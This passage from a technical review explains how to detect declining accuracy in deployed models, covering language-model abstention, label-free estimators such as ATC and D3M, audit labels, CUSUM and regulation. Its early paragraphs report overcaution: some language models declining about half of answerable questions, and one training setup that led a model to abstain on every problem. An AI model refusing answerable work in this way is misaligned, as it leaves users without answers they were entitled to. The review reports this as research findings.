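| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Fable 5.1 and Astra. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

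Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is available, which seems too harsh because a model that doesn't know the answer ought to abstain. Their figures imply that, when the right answer was available, Astra answered 37% of the questions and got about nine in ten of those right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly all of them and got fewer than six in ten right. By the standard of selective risk, Astra's caution worked well. But its abstentions rose by only 11 points when the right answer was missing. If Astra had noticed each time, they should have risen by about 34 points, because it chose the right answer on about 34% of all the questions when that answer was available.

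Frequent abstention can also mean that a model is cautious about everything. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. Among its six main models, the share of made-up answers ranged from 7% to 73%, but models that abstained more on these concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each gave correct descriptions 39% of the time, but one made things up in 30% of its answers and the other in 59%, because the first abstained more. But three other models declined about half of all questions, which limits their usefulness.

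Part of the cause may be how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", it penalizes declining as much as an error. In Chow's rule, c is then 1 and the threshold is 0, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

The obvious remedy is to give partial credit for declining during training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, tried rewarding a right answer with 1 point, a wrong one with 0 and abstention with something in between. With standard reinforcement learning, a small model soon abstained on every training problem. Once a model almost never attempts an answer, it almost never earns the reward for a right one, so training has little to push it back. Their alternative, GracefulRL,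 maximises:

(1 − r) log P(right) + r log(1 − P(wrong))

Here r sets how strongly the training favours caution. If the model stops giving right answers, the first logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the training keeps pushing the model to attempt answers.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems when told always to attempt an answer and 8.9% when told to be careful. Its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from declining at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. The model's training carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, it scored 0.677 on a measure of how well a model declines unanswerable questions without declining answerable ones, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same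 size.

Even so, a language model's abstention rate is not a dependable sign of decline. The rate varies so much between models that it is informative mainly when compared with the same model's past rate, and a software update can change it suddenly. It may also stay low when facts change. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on one set of questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, more accurate models tended to abstain less.

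## Estimating accuracy without labels

Flag rates, confidence scores and abstention counts can all stay level while a classifier gets worse, so researchers have looked for better ways to estimate a model's current accuracy from unlabelled data, meaning its inputs and outputs. Some of these methods work well, but only under assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the unlabelled data.

### Two explanations for the same X-rays

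Suppose the hospital's 1,000 daily X-rays differ only in whether they show a shadow. The classifier calls an image abnormal if it has a shadow and normal otherwise. At release, 200 patients a day are ill, and shadows appear in 190 of them and in 40 of the 800 healthy patients. The classifier therefore misses 10 ill patients and raises 40 false alarms, for the usual total of 50 errors.

One month, the number of X-rays with a shadow rises from 230 a day to 500. This could have happened in at least two ways:

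- An outbreak has made more people ill. As before, 95% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have a shadow, so 500 shadows mean that 500 patients are ill. The classifier misses 25 of them and raises 25 false alarms. Its error rate is still 5%.
- A clinic has started referring people because an earlier scan showed a shadow. As before, 83% of patients with a shadow are ill, so 87 of the 500 are healthy. About 6 of the 500 patients with clear images are ill. The error rate is now 9.3%, well over the 8% limit.

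The images, the classifier's answers and its confidence scores are the same in both cases, so any monitor that receives only these must behave the same way in both. It will either raise a false alarm in the outbreak or miss the failure caused by the referrals. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that detects the failure 30% of the time will also raise a false alarm 30% of the time in the outbreak. More data doesn't help either, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* points out. A million more X-rays would give a more exact count of shadows, but would not show why the count had risen.

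Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the old distribution P(X, Y) and the new input distribution P(X) perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if these facts, together with their assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible new P(Y | X). In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

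Earlier work on domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model over from one dataset to another, met the same obstacle. Its guarantees include a term, λ, for how well a single classifier could fit both the old and new labels. A useful guarantee requires some control over how the old and new labels relate, but according to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), λ generally can't be estimated without labels for the new data.

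### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

The outbreak is an example of label shift, and the referrals are an example of covariate shift. If the hospital knows which of these has happened, it can estimate the new error rate by reweighting its old labelled images:

new error rate = (1/n) Σ_i w_i × e_i

Here n is the number of old images, e_i is 1 if the classifier got image i wrong and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the image's weight. Under covariate shift, the weight is the new frequency of that kind of image divided by its old frequency, which is 500/230 for images with a shadow and 500/770 for clear ones. The 40 old false alarms then count as 87 and the 10 misses as about 6. Under label shift, the weight is the new frequency of the image's class divided by its old frequency, which is 500/200 for ill patients and 500/800 for healthy ones. The 10 misses then count as 25, and so do the 40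 false alarms. Reweighting for covariate shift also requires that every kind of new image occurred among the old ones.

Garg and colleagues show that no single method can be right under both assumptions, so the hospital has to use another source, such as its referral records, to find out what changed.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what a wrong assumption costs. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service. In one test, customers really did use the service less. In another, a fault in the data pipeline replaced half of the customers' activity records with zeros, although their behaviour had not changed. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed, while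 optimal transport, as they used it, assumes that only the records have. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but less accurate than assuming no change when the assumption failed. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the pipeline for faults, then reproducing any fault on old labelled data to measure its effect.

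Some systems avoid the problem because they receive a few known answers along with their inputs. A mobile phone, for example, sends pilot signals that the base station knows in advance and uses to estimate how the radio channel distorts the other signals. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) withheld some pilots from a model that estimates the channel, then measured its error by comparing its output with the measurements at those points and subtracting the expected noise. In simulations, their drift detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 after they adjusted how they set the threshold. But the measured error does not fully reflect the error that matters to users. In one test, always choosing the estimator with the lowest measured error lost 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17%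 for a conventional estimator.

### Testing whether the data have changed

X-rays do not come with pilot signals, so the simplest approach is to test for any change at all. A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Black box shift detection (BBSD) applies one to the classifier's output probabilities:

1. Take a batch of images from release and a recent batch, and run the classifier on both.
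2. For every possible confidence level, compare the share of each batch that falls below it.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Raise an alarm if chance would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time.

Suppose 15% of the X-ray classifier's answers had confidence below 90% at release, and 18% do this week. With 7,000 images in each batch, any gap above about 2.3 percentage points raises an alarm, so this 3-point gap does. With 1,000 images in each, the gap would have to exceed 6.1 points.

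Other tests detect changes in the inputs. In a classifier two-sample test, engineers train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed.

These tests often raise alarms over harmless shifts because they detect changes in the data whether or not those changes make the model less accurate. If a technician starts printing the date in a corner of each X-ray, the second classifier can learn to separate old from new almost perfectly, even if the diagnoses are just as accurate as before. Larger batches make this worse because they let the test detect smaller changes, eventually including ones too small to matter. With 30,000 images in each batch, a gap of 1.1 points is enough for an alarm.

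### Turning confidence into an error rate

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, estimates the error rate directly:

1. Take labelled images from release that the classifier did not train on, and count its errors.
2. Find the confidence threshold that has exactly that many images below it.
3. Estimate the current error rate as the share of new images that fall below the same threshold.

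In the invented calibration example above, the classifier made 50 errors at release and gave 50 answers with confidence below 70%, so ATC sets its threshold at 70%. Only the number of errors and the number of low-confidence answers have to match, and 31 of the 50 low-confidence answers were right. If 80 of a later day's 1,000 answers fell below 70%, ATC would estimate an error rate of 8%. But in the example, confidence had not changed by day 105, so ATC would still estimate 5% when the true error rate was 8%.

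Garg and colleagues compared ATC with simpler estimates. One takes average confidence as the accuracy. Another takes the rate at which two separately trained models disagree as the error rate. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling and with ATC using entropy as its confidence score:

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
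|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar types | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar types | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its typical error is larger than the hospital's 3-point margin in three of the five. The last row most resembles the case of a new group of patients, and there ATC is off by more than 11 points.

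ATC provably estimates accuracy correctly in one simple setting. The classifier uses a reliable feature and a shortcut, like the chest tube that can stand in for fluid around the lung, and the only change is in how often the shortcut agrees with the right answer. If the reliable feature also becomes less pronounced, ATC overestimates accuracy.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) refines the idea with MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class. A classifier trained on few abnormal images tends to be overconfident when it predicts "normal" and underconfident when it predicts "abnormal", and a single correction cannot fix both. Separate corrections also let MOVAL estimate the share of abnormal cases that the classifier catches, which matters more to a hospital than overall accuracy. On real-world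 classification tasks, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, and it still depends on confidence falling when accuracy does.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Estimates based on average confidence got worse when the mix of labels predicted by a radar detector shifted from its usual mix. A method that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference was more stable, with most errors below 10 percentage points. Errors of that size are still too large for the hospital, and the method depends on the true mix of labels staying roughly the same.

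Another approach is to learn from past shifts how unlabelled signals relate to accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator that turns measured differences between old and new data into an accuracy estimate with a margin of error. Amoukou and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), train an error estimator and monitor its output in place of the true error. The risk is that the next shift will not resemble the past ones. Garg and colleagues fitted a confidence-based estimate to labelled shifts in familiar types of living things. This reduced its average error on unfamiliar types from 24 points to 13, but plain ATC had an average error of only 10 without such fitting.

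### Models that agree only where the data leave no choice

Another approach relies on the fact that many models can fit the same training data equally well. These models should agree on inputs whose answers the training data determine, but they can disagree on inputs that the data barely constrain, so the deployed model's answer there depends partly on chance. If the models can disagree much more than usual on a new batch of images, the deployed model is probably less reliable on that batch.

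Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this into a test called Detectron:

1. Take a small unlabelled batch of new images, such as 50.
2. Train a new classifier to give the right answers on the training data but to contradict the deployed one on the new batch.
3. Set aside the images on which it succeeds, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Stop after five classifiers.
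4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed.
5. Do the same with 100 batches of familiar images, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

The training has to prioritize the old data, or the new classifiers would disagree on everything. Detectron gives each training example a weight of 1 and each new image a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the batch size. With 50 new images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than one correct answer on the training data. Training for too long still spoils the test, because the classifiers eventually learn to disagree on every batch, whether or not it resembles the training data.

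Rosenfeld and Garg used disagreement in 2023 to put an upper limit on the error rate, as *ODD* (2025) explains. They train a "critic", a model that agrees with the deployed one on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. Leaving out a margin for sampling error, the limit is:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data)

If the X-ray classifier's old error rate is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 6% of new ones, the new error rate is at most 9%, so the hospital could not rule out a failure. This limit assumes that the classifier disagrees with the correct labels no more than it does with the worst critic, which is reasonable with a new scanner but not after a change in the diagnostic standard.

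The limit also assumes that training finds the worst critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training objectives behind both Detectron and this limit can fail to find it, even with unlimited data. The limit would then be too low and give false reassurance. The paper's replacement objective found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases tested and made Detectron better at detecting harmful shifts.

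### D3M

Detectron has to train new classifiers for every batch it checks, and it needs the original training data. A hospital may not be allowed to keep past patients' records for this purpose. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-stage method that avoids both requirements.

The classifier has a Bayesian last layer, so it produces a distribution over logits for each image instead of a single set. It predicts the label with the highest average probability under that distribution.

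**Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of m familiar images that the classifier did not train on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the distributions and compares each set with the official answers:

d_k = (number of images where set k differs from the official answers) / m

φ = the largest of d_1, ..., d_5000

It repeats this for 1,000 familiar batches and stores the 1,000 values of φ.

At deployment, D3M computes φ for each new batch in the same way and raises an alarm if φ reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the stored values. With α at 10%, about one familiar batch in ten will raise a false alarm. For example, suppose 90% of familiar batches of 50 have a maximum disagreement below 20%. If one of the 5,000 sets differs from the official answers on 14 of 50 new images, and no set differs on more, φ is 28% and D3M raises an alarm.

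The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of small photographs in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, on which many models do slightly worse. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images that may show cancer, with training images from three hospitals and test images from another. The heart-disease data come from patients in Cleveland and Hungary for training and in Switzerland and Long Beach for testing. The table shows the share of 50-case batches that raised an alarm, with the standard deviation across ten runs for D3M:

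| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
| Detectron | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| BBSD (output shift) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

Methods based on disagreement detected the subtle shift to CIFAR-10.1 far better than the tests for change did, and two of those tests detected it no more often than their false alarm rate. On Camelyon17, where the images look more obviously different, most methods did well with 50 images. With 10 images, Detectron still detected the shift in 97% of batches and D3M in 89%, while BBSD detected it in 16%.

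The comparison is biased in D3M's favor, however. D3M's results use a 10% false alarm rate, but the other rows match the figures that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. In Ginsberg and colleagues' tests, an entropy-based version of Detectron did better still, at 0.92 on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.00 on the other two. The D3M researchers also tuned its settings to detect these particular shifts, and counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could check the false alarm rate in advance, but it couldn't tune the monitor to a shift that hasn't happened yet.

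The heart-disease result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 around an average of 0.69, so an unlucky training run could leave a hospital with a monitor that misses most shifted batches. With larger batches of 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of shifted batches on all three datasets.

The other main test of D3M was whether it avoids false alarms. The researchers used records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict who would die within 14 days. They trained the model on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018. The model's accuracy barely changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while rival methods raised more. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the shift. D3M's main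 advantage over simple tests for change was therefore that it raised fewer false alarms.

D3M's theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised version with two labels, and they assume that the right answers do not change. If radiologists adopt a new diagnostic standard, the alternative sets of answers will disagree exactly as much as before. The theory also shows that D3M can fail even under covariate shift if the classifier is poorly trained. Equally good models may then disagree on familiar images as much as on new ones, and no amount of new data will make D3M reliable.

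### A newer test for models that are not retrained

D3M needs a special last layer, which many existing models lack. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a disagreement test called CALD for large pretrained models for tables, such as patient records. These models take a table of labelled examples in their input and predict labels for new rows without further training.

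CALD briefly adjusts a copy of the model's final part, aiming to keep it correct on a small labelled "anchor" set while making it contradict the model's original answers on the new batch. These two goals conflict when the batch is familiar, so the error on the anchor set stays fairly high. They interfere less when the batch is unfamiliar, and the anchor error falls further. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is lower than on nearly all familiar batches.

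On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts, and it had the best balance between detecting these and raising false alarms on harmless shifts. The theory behind it is weaker than these results. It guarantees a lower anchor error only for extreme shifts, and the researchers checked ten datasets and found none that met this condition. Conflict fell as expected on nine of the ten. The limit on false alarms also requires settings fixed in advance, but the main results used a learning rate chosen with known shifted data.

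### How much notice an alarm gives

All these methods estimate the model's performance on inputs it has already received. If new scanners raise the error rate to 9% overnight, about 18 patients will have wrong results by the time D3M has collected 200 images, unless the hospital withholds results until the check is complete.

An alarm can still come before functional failure if the decline is gradual. But the benchmark figures don't show how early, because every case in those batches came from the shifted data. In the earlier example, the slowly growing new group of patients makes up only about 11% of images on day 75, the deadline for starting repairs. A batch of 50 would contain five or six of their images. The hospital could use larger batches, but it would also have to manage false alarms. Checking once a day at a 10% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a month even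 with no shift, unless the hospital used a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking.

Some label-free signals improve as accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested older language models on reasoning problems with their earlier exchanges left in the conversation. Accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before a monitor could have established a baseline. When the researchers replayed the data with a sudden switch to this condition, automatic quality scores rose as accuracy fell, because the failing models' replies stayed coherent and became more alike.

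Measuring performance directly can also reveal damage as quickly as monitoring a model's internals. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), researchers deliberately damaged language models during further training, for example by repeating data. They tracked the rank of the models' internal features, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features use. Their combined rank monitor raised an alarm in every run within 10 to 60 training steps. Measuring how well the model predicted a fixed sample of text revealed the damage just as soon in all but one run, where the rank monitor was ten steps ahead. A fixed sample was enough because the models themselves were changing. The hospital's classifier does not change, so only new X-rays with new labels could reveal a decline.

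## Auditing with labels and setting the alarm

A few correct answers can show whether a rise in shadows came from an outbreak or from a change in referrals, which unlabelled X-rays could not. An audit label is a correct answer obtained for a sampled case after deployment, to check the model. Suppose the hospital picks 50 of its 1,000 daily images at random, and a radiologist reads each one without seeing the classifier's answer. This gives 350 labels a week. The classifier would be wrong on about 18 of them in the outbreak, where its error rate stays at 5%, and on about 33 after the change in referrals, where the rate is 9.3%. Chance moves these counts by only four or five, so one week is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

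The same sample can reveal a new diagnostic standard, provided the radiologists apply it. Its precision depends almost entirely on the number of labels, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 5% and n at 350, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. A hospital with ten times as many X-rays would need no more labels to reach the same precision.

The sample has to include images the classifier is confident about. Radiologists already read the images it declines, but those contain none of its confident mistakes. Small groups of images also need extra labels. The 100 daily images from portable machines would supply only about five of the 50, so a fault confined to those machines could go unnoticed for weeks.

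### Labels that mislead

A radiologist can read an X-ray the next day, but a biopsy result may take weeks, and each day of delay shortens the lead time by a day.

Labels can also be selective. If the hospital orders follow-up scans only for patients whose images the classifier flags as abnormal, it will find the false alarms but none of the missed cases. If the classifier then began to miss more cases without raising more false alarms, the hospital's records would look as good as before. Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

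Predictions can change the outcomes used to check them. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis. Doctors treat 80 of them, and the treatment prevents half the cases. Sepsis then develops in 16 treated and 8 untreated patients, so the recorded rate is 24% and the model appears to overestimate the risk, although its estimates were correct.

Leaving out the treated patients removes the outcomes that treatment altered, but leaves mostly patients the model considered low-risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare predicted with actual risk among untreated patients who received the same prediction. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients develop sepsis, matching the predicted 40%. This comparison is valid if, among patients with the same prediction and other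 recorded details, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. Even if that choice introduces a bias, the comparison can still detect a change as long as the bias stays constant.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But if doctors trust a model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags as high-risk, few untreated patients remain, and detection slows.

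### The CUSUM test

One week's labels are too few to detect a slow decline, so the hospital has to combine evidence from many weeks. On day 75, when the hypothetical classifier's error rate is 7.1%, the radiologists would expect to find about 25 errors in 350 labels instead of 18, a difference of less than two standard deviations.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, does this with one running number. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. The hospital chooses two error rates to compare, here 5% for a healthy classifier and 8% for a failed one. Each label then adds its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 8% than at 5%:

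- a wrong answer adds log(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470
- a right answer adds log(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.0321

The running sum W starts at zero and never goes below it:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n)

Here Z_n is the amount for label n. The hospital raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

At a true error rate of p, each label changes the sum by an average of 0.470p − 0.0321(1 − p). This is −0.00698 at 5% and +0.00808 at 8%, so the sum tends to fall while the classifier is healthy and rise once it has failed. Without the reset, 100 healthy days at 50 labels a day would lower the sum to about −35, and if the classifier then failed, it would take some 4,300 labels to bring the sum back to zero.

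A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones later. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review the theory behind this trade-off. Setting h = log γ guarantees an average of at least γ labels between false alarms. The delay after a sudden change is then approximately:

delay ≈ log γ / I

Here I is the average rise per label after the change. If the hospital wants at least 100,000 labels between false alarms, h is log(100,000) = 11.51. After a sudden jump to 8%, the delay is 11.51 / 0.00808, or about 1,425 labels. At 50 labels a day, that takes 28 days. By then the classifier has already failed and has misread about 850 more images than usual.

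Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only log 10 = 2.30 to the threshold, which requires 285 more labels, or about six days. A better formula would not help much, because George Moustakides proved in 1986, as Tartakovsky and colleagues recount, that no test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM if the distributions before and after the change are known.

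### Slow decline and the number of labels

In the main example, the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. The average change per label is negative until the error rate passes 6.4%, which happens on about day 49. A simple approximation treats the sum as zero until then and afterwards adds up the average changes, ignoring chance. With m labels a day, the expected sum on day t is:

W ≈ 0.0000717 × m × (t − 48.7)²

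Setting this equal to 11.51 gives the day on which the expected path crosses the threshold:

- 50 labels a day: t = 48.7 + √(11.51 / 0.003586) = 48.7 + 56.7, or about day 105
- 500 labels a day: t = 48.7 + √(11.51 / 0.03586) = 48.7 + 17.9, or about day 67

| | 50 labels a day | 500 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a sudden jump to 8% | 28 days | 3 days |
| Expected alarm under the slow rise | Day 105 | Day 67 |
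| Lead time under the slow rise | None | 38 days |
| Guaranteed average time between false alarms | 2,000 days | 200 days |

With 50 labels a day, the alarm comes on the day the classifier fails. With 500, it comes eight days before the day-75 deadline for starting a repair, but radiologists have to read half of all the images. By the same formula, about 230 labels a day would be just enough to meet the deadline. Any delay in getting the labels delays the alarm by the same amount, so if they arrived three weeks late, even 500 a day would give an alarm only on day 88.

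The threshold limits false alarms per label, so collecting labels ten times as fast allows false alarms ten times as often in calendar time. Raising h to log(1,000,000) = 13.8 would restore the guarantee of 2,000 days and delay the expected alarm by only one day, from day 67 to day 68.

These dates are somewhat pessimistic. The guarantee of 100,000 labels is a minimum, and a standard approximation to the actual average is:

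average labels between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.00698

With h at 11.51, this comes to about 14 million. A threshold of 6.6 would be enough for an average of 100,000, and with 50 labels a day the expected path would cross it on day 92. The sum is also usually somewhat above zero on day 49 by chance, so alarms will tend to come before the expected path crosses the threshold. At 50 labels a day, some alarms would meet the day-75 deadline, but the hospital could not rely on that. Simulating the test before using it would give better estimates.

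CUSUM also depends on the two rates the hospital chose. If the error rate settled at 6%, the sum would still tend to fall and an alarm would come only by chance, which is reasonable here because 6% meets the requirement. But if the hospital has underestimated the classifier's normal error rate, and it is really 6.5%, the sum will drift upwards from the first day.

### Checking as often as one likes

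Many monitors test each day whether the recent error rate is higher than normal, often with a 5% false alarm rate for each test. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that repeating such a test will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in language model evaluation. A rolling-window test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

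Dividing the 5% among all the checks would fix this, but it makes each check too strict, because it ignores how much data successive checks share. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that remains valid however often one looks:

1. Use labelled cases from release to calculate an upper limit U on the original error rate.
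2. After each new label, calculate a lower limit L on the error rate since monitoring began. Make these limits wide enough that, with high probability, all of them hold at once.
3. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε, where ε is the increase that the hospital will tolerate.

The test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm, where δ is chosen in advance, whereas CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually and controls only how often. The test also allows for uncertainty about the original error rate and works with labels that arrive late.

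An alarm that tracks errors can ignore harmless changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They set the alarm to tolerate a rise in error of up to 10 percentage points, and only moving the digits off-centre consistently did enough damage to trigger it.

This test is poorly suited to a slow decline because it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. In the hospital example, that average reaches 8% only on day 210, when the current rate is already 11%. A tolerance of one point would help, but the average would still not pass 6% until day 70, and the test would then need more labels to confirm the rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This excludes the good early months from the newer tests, but the guarantee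 becomes an average time between false alarms, as in CUSUM, instead of a limit on the chance of ever raising one.

Conformal test martingales, which *WATCH* (2025) reviews and extends, test whether the cases are still exchangeable. For each new case, the monitor calculates what share of the cases so far are at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the shares are not spread evenly. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the change need not be harmful.

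Newer methods try to get more from each label. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels of unlabelled cases, then use a few true labels to correct its bias:

estimated error = apparent error on unlabelled cases + (true error − apparent error on labelled cases)

The apparent error is the rate at which the deployed model disagrees with the guessed labels. One experiment gradually added noise to small photographs and provided one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The guessed labels therefore shortened the delay from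 about 200 steps to about 160. The experiment also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many hospitals would accept.

Tests that allow checking at any time can be slower to detect changes. In the simulated streams of *What Changed?* (2026), one such test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

The guarantees also fail when their assumptions don't hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through detectors that are supposed to limit false alarms, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends running the monitor on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm. This check would be especially useful in a hospital, because errors may cluster, for example when one patient has several X-rays.

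### What organisations do

Two literature reviews suggest that auditing with labels is far from universal. One of them, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), covers 136 academic and industry sources. It explains that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors use changes in the inputs or predictions instead.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 sources about deployed systems. The most commonly monitored properties included operational performance, such as speed and server errors, and changes in inputs and predictions. Only two sources monitored concept shift, which is the hardest change to detect from unlabelled data. Fifteen reported trouble getting the correct answers needed to check predictions. These answers can arrive late, never arrive, or become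 impossible to observe because someone acted on the prediction.

Detection and alerting were mostly automatic, but people still set up the monitors and investigated the alarms. The most common complaints were difficulty finding which component had caused a problem (31 sources) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30 sources).

There is little evidence that these monitors work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in a live system. More than half of the 94 sources were industry material such as vendors' websites, so these counts reflect what people publish about monitoring, which may not match what organisations do.

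Banks have more established habits for checking credit models. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) lists their usual checks, including AUROC, calibration, and measures of how stable the inputs and scores are. It proposes a monthly test that takes the number of defaults as given and checks whether they fell on the loans the model had rated as risky, so a rise in total defaults does not by itself raise an alarm.

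It would be a mistake to check only AUROC, because a model's predicted risks can become less accurate while its AUROC stays about the same. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict sudden kidney damage, in which this happened. The models still ranked patients about equally well, but a doctor who treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would have treated the wrong number of patients.

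### What regulators ask for

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. This requirement was originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The Act does not specify how many audit labels to collect or the maximum delay for detecting a decline, so providers have to choose and justify both.

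In autumn 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited comments on how to detect, assess and reduce changes in the performance of AI medical devices, with a deadline of 1 December, according to Law (2025), in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a discussion paper in which the agency asks for ways to detect changes in both inputs and outputs. The FDA also develops its own monitoring tools, described in its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. These requests and research projects do not oblige a manufacturer to audit a model's accuracy.

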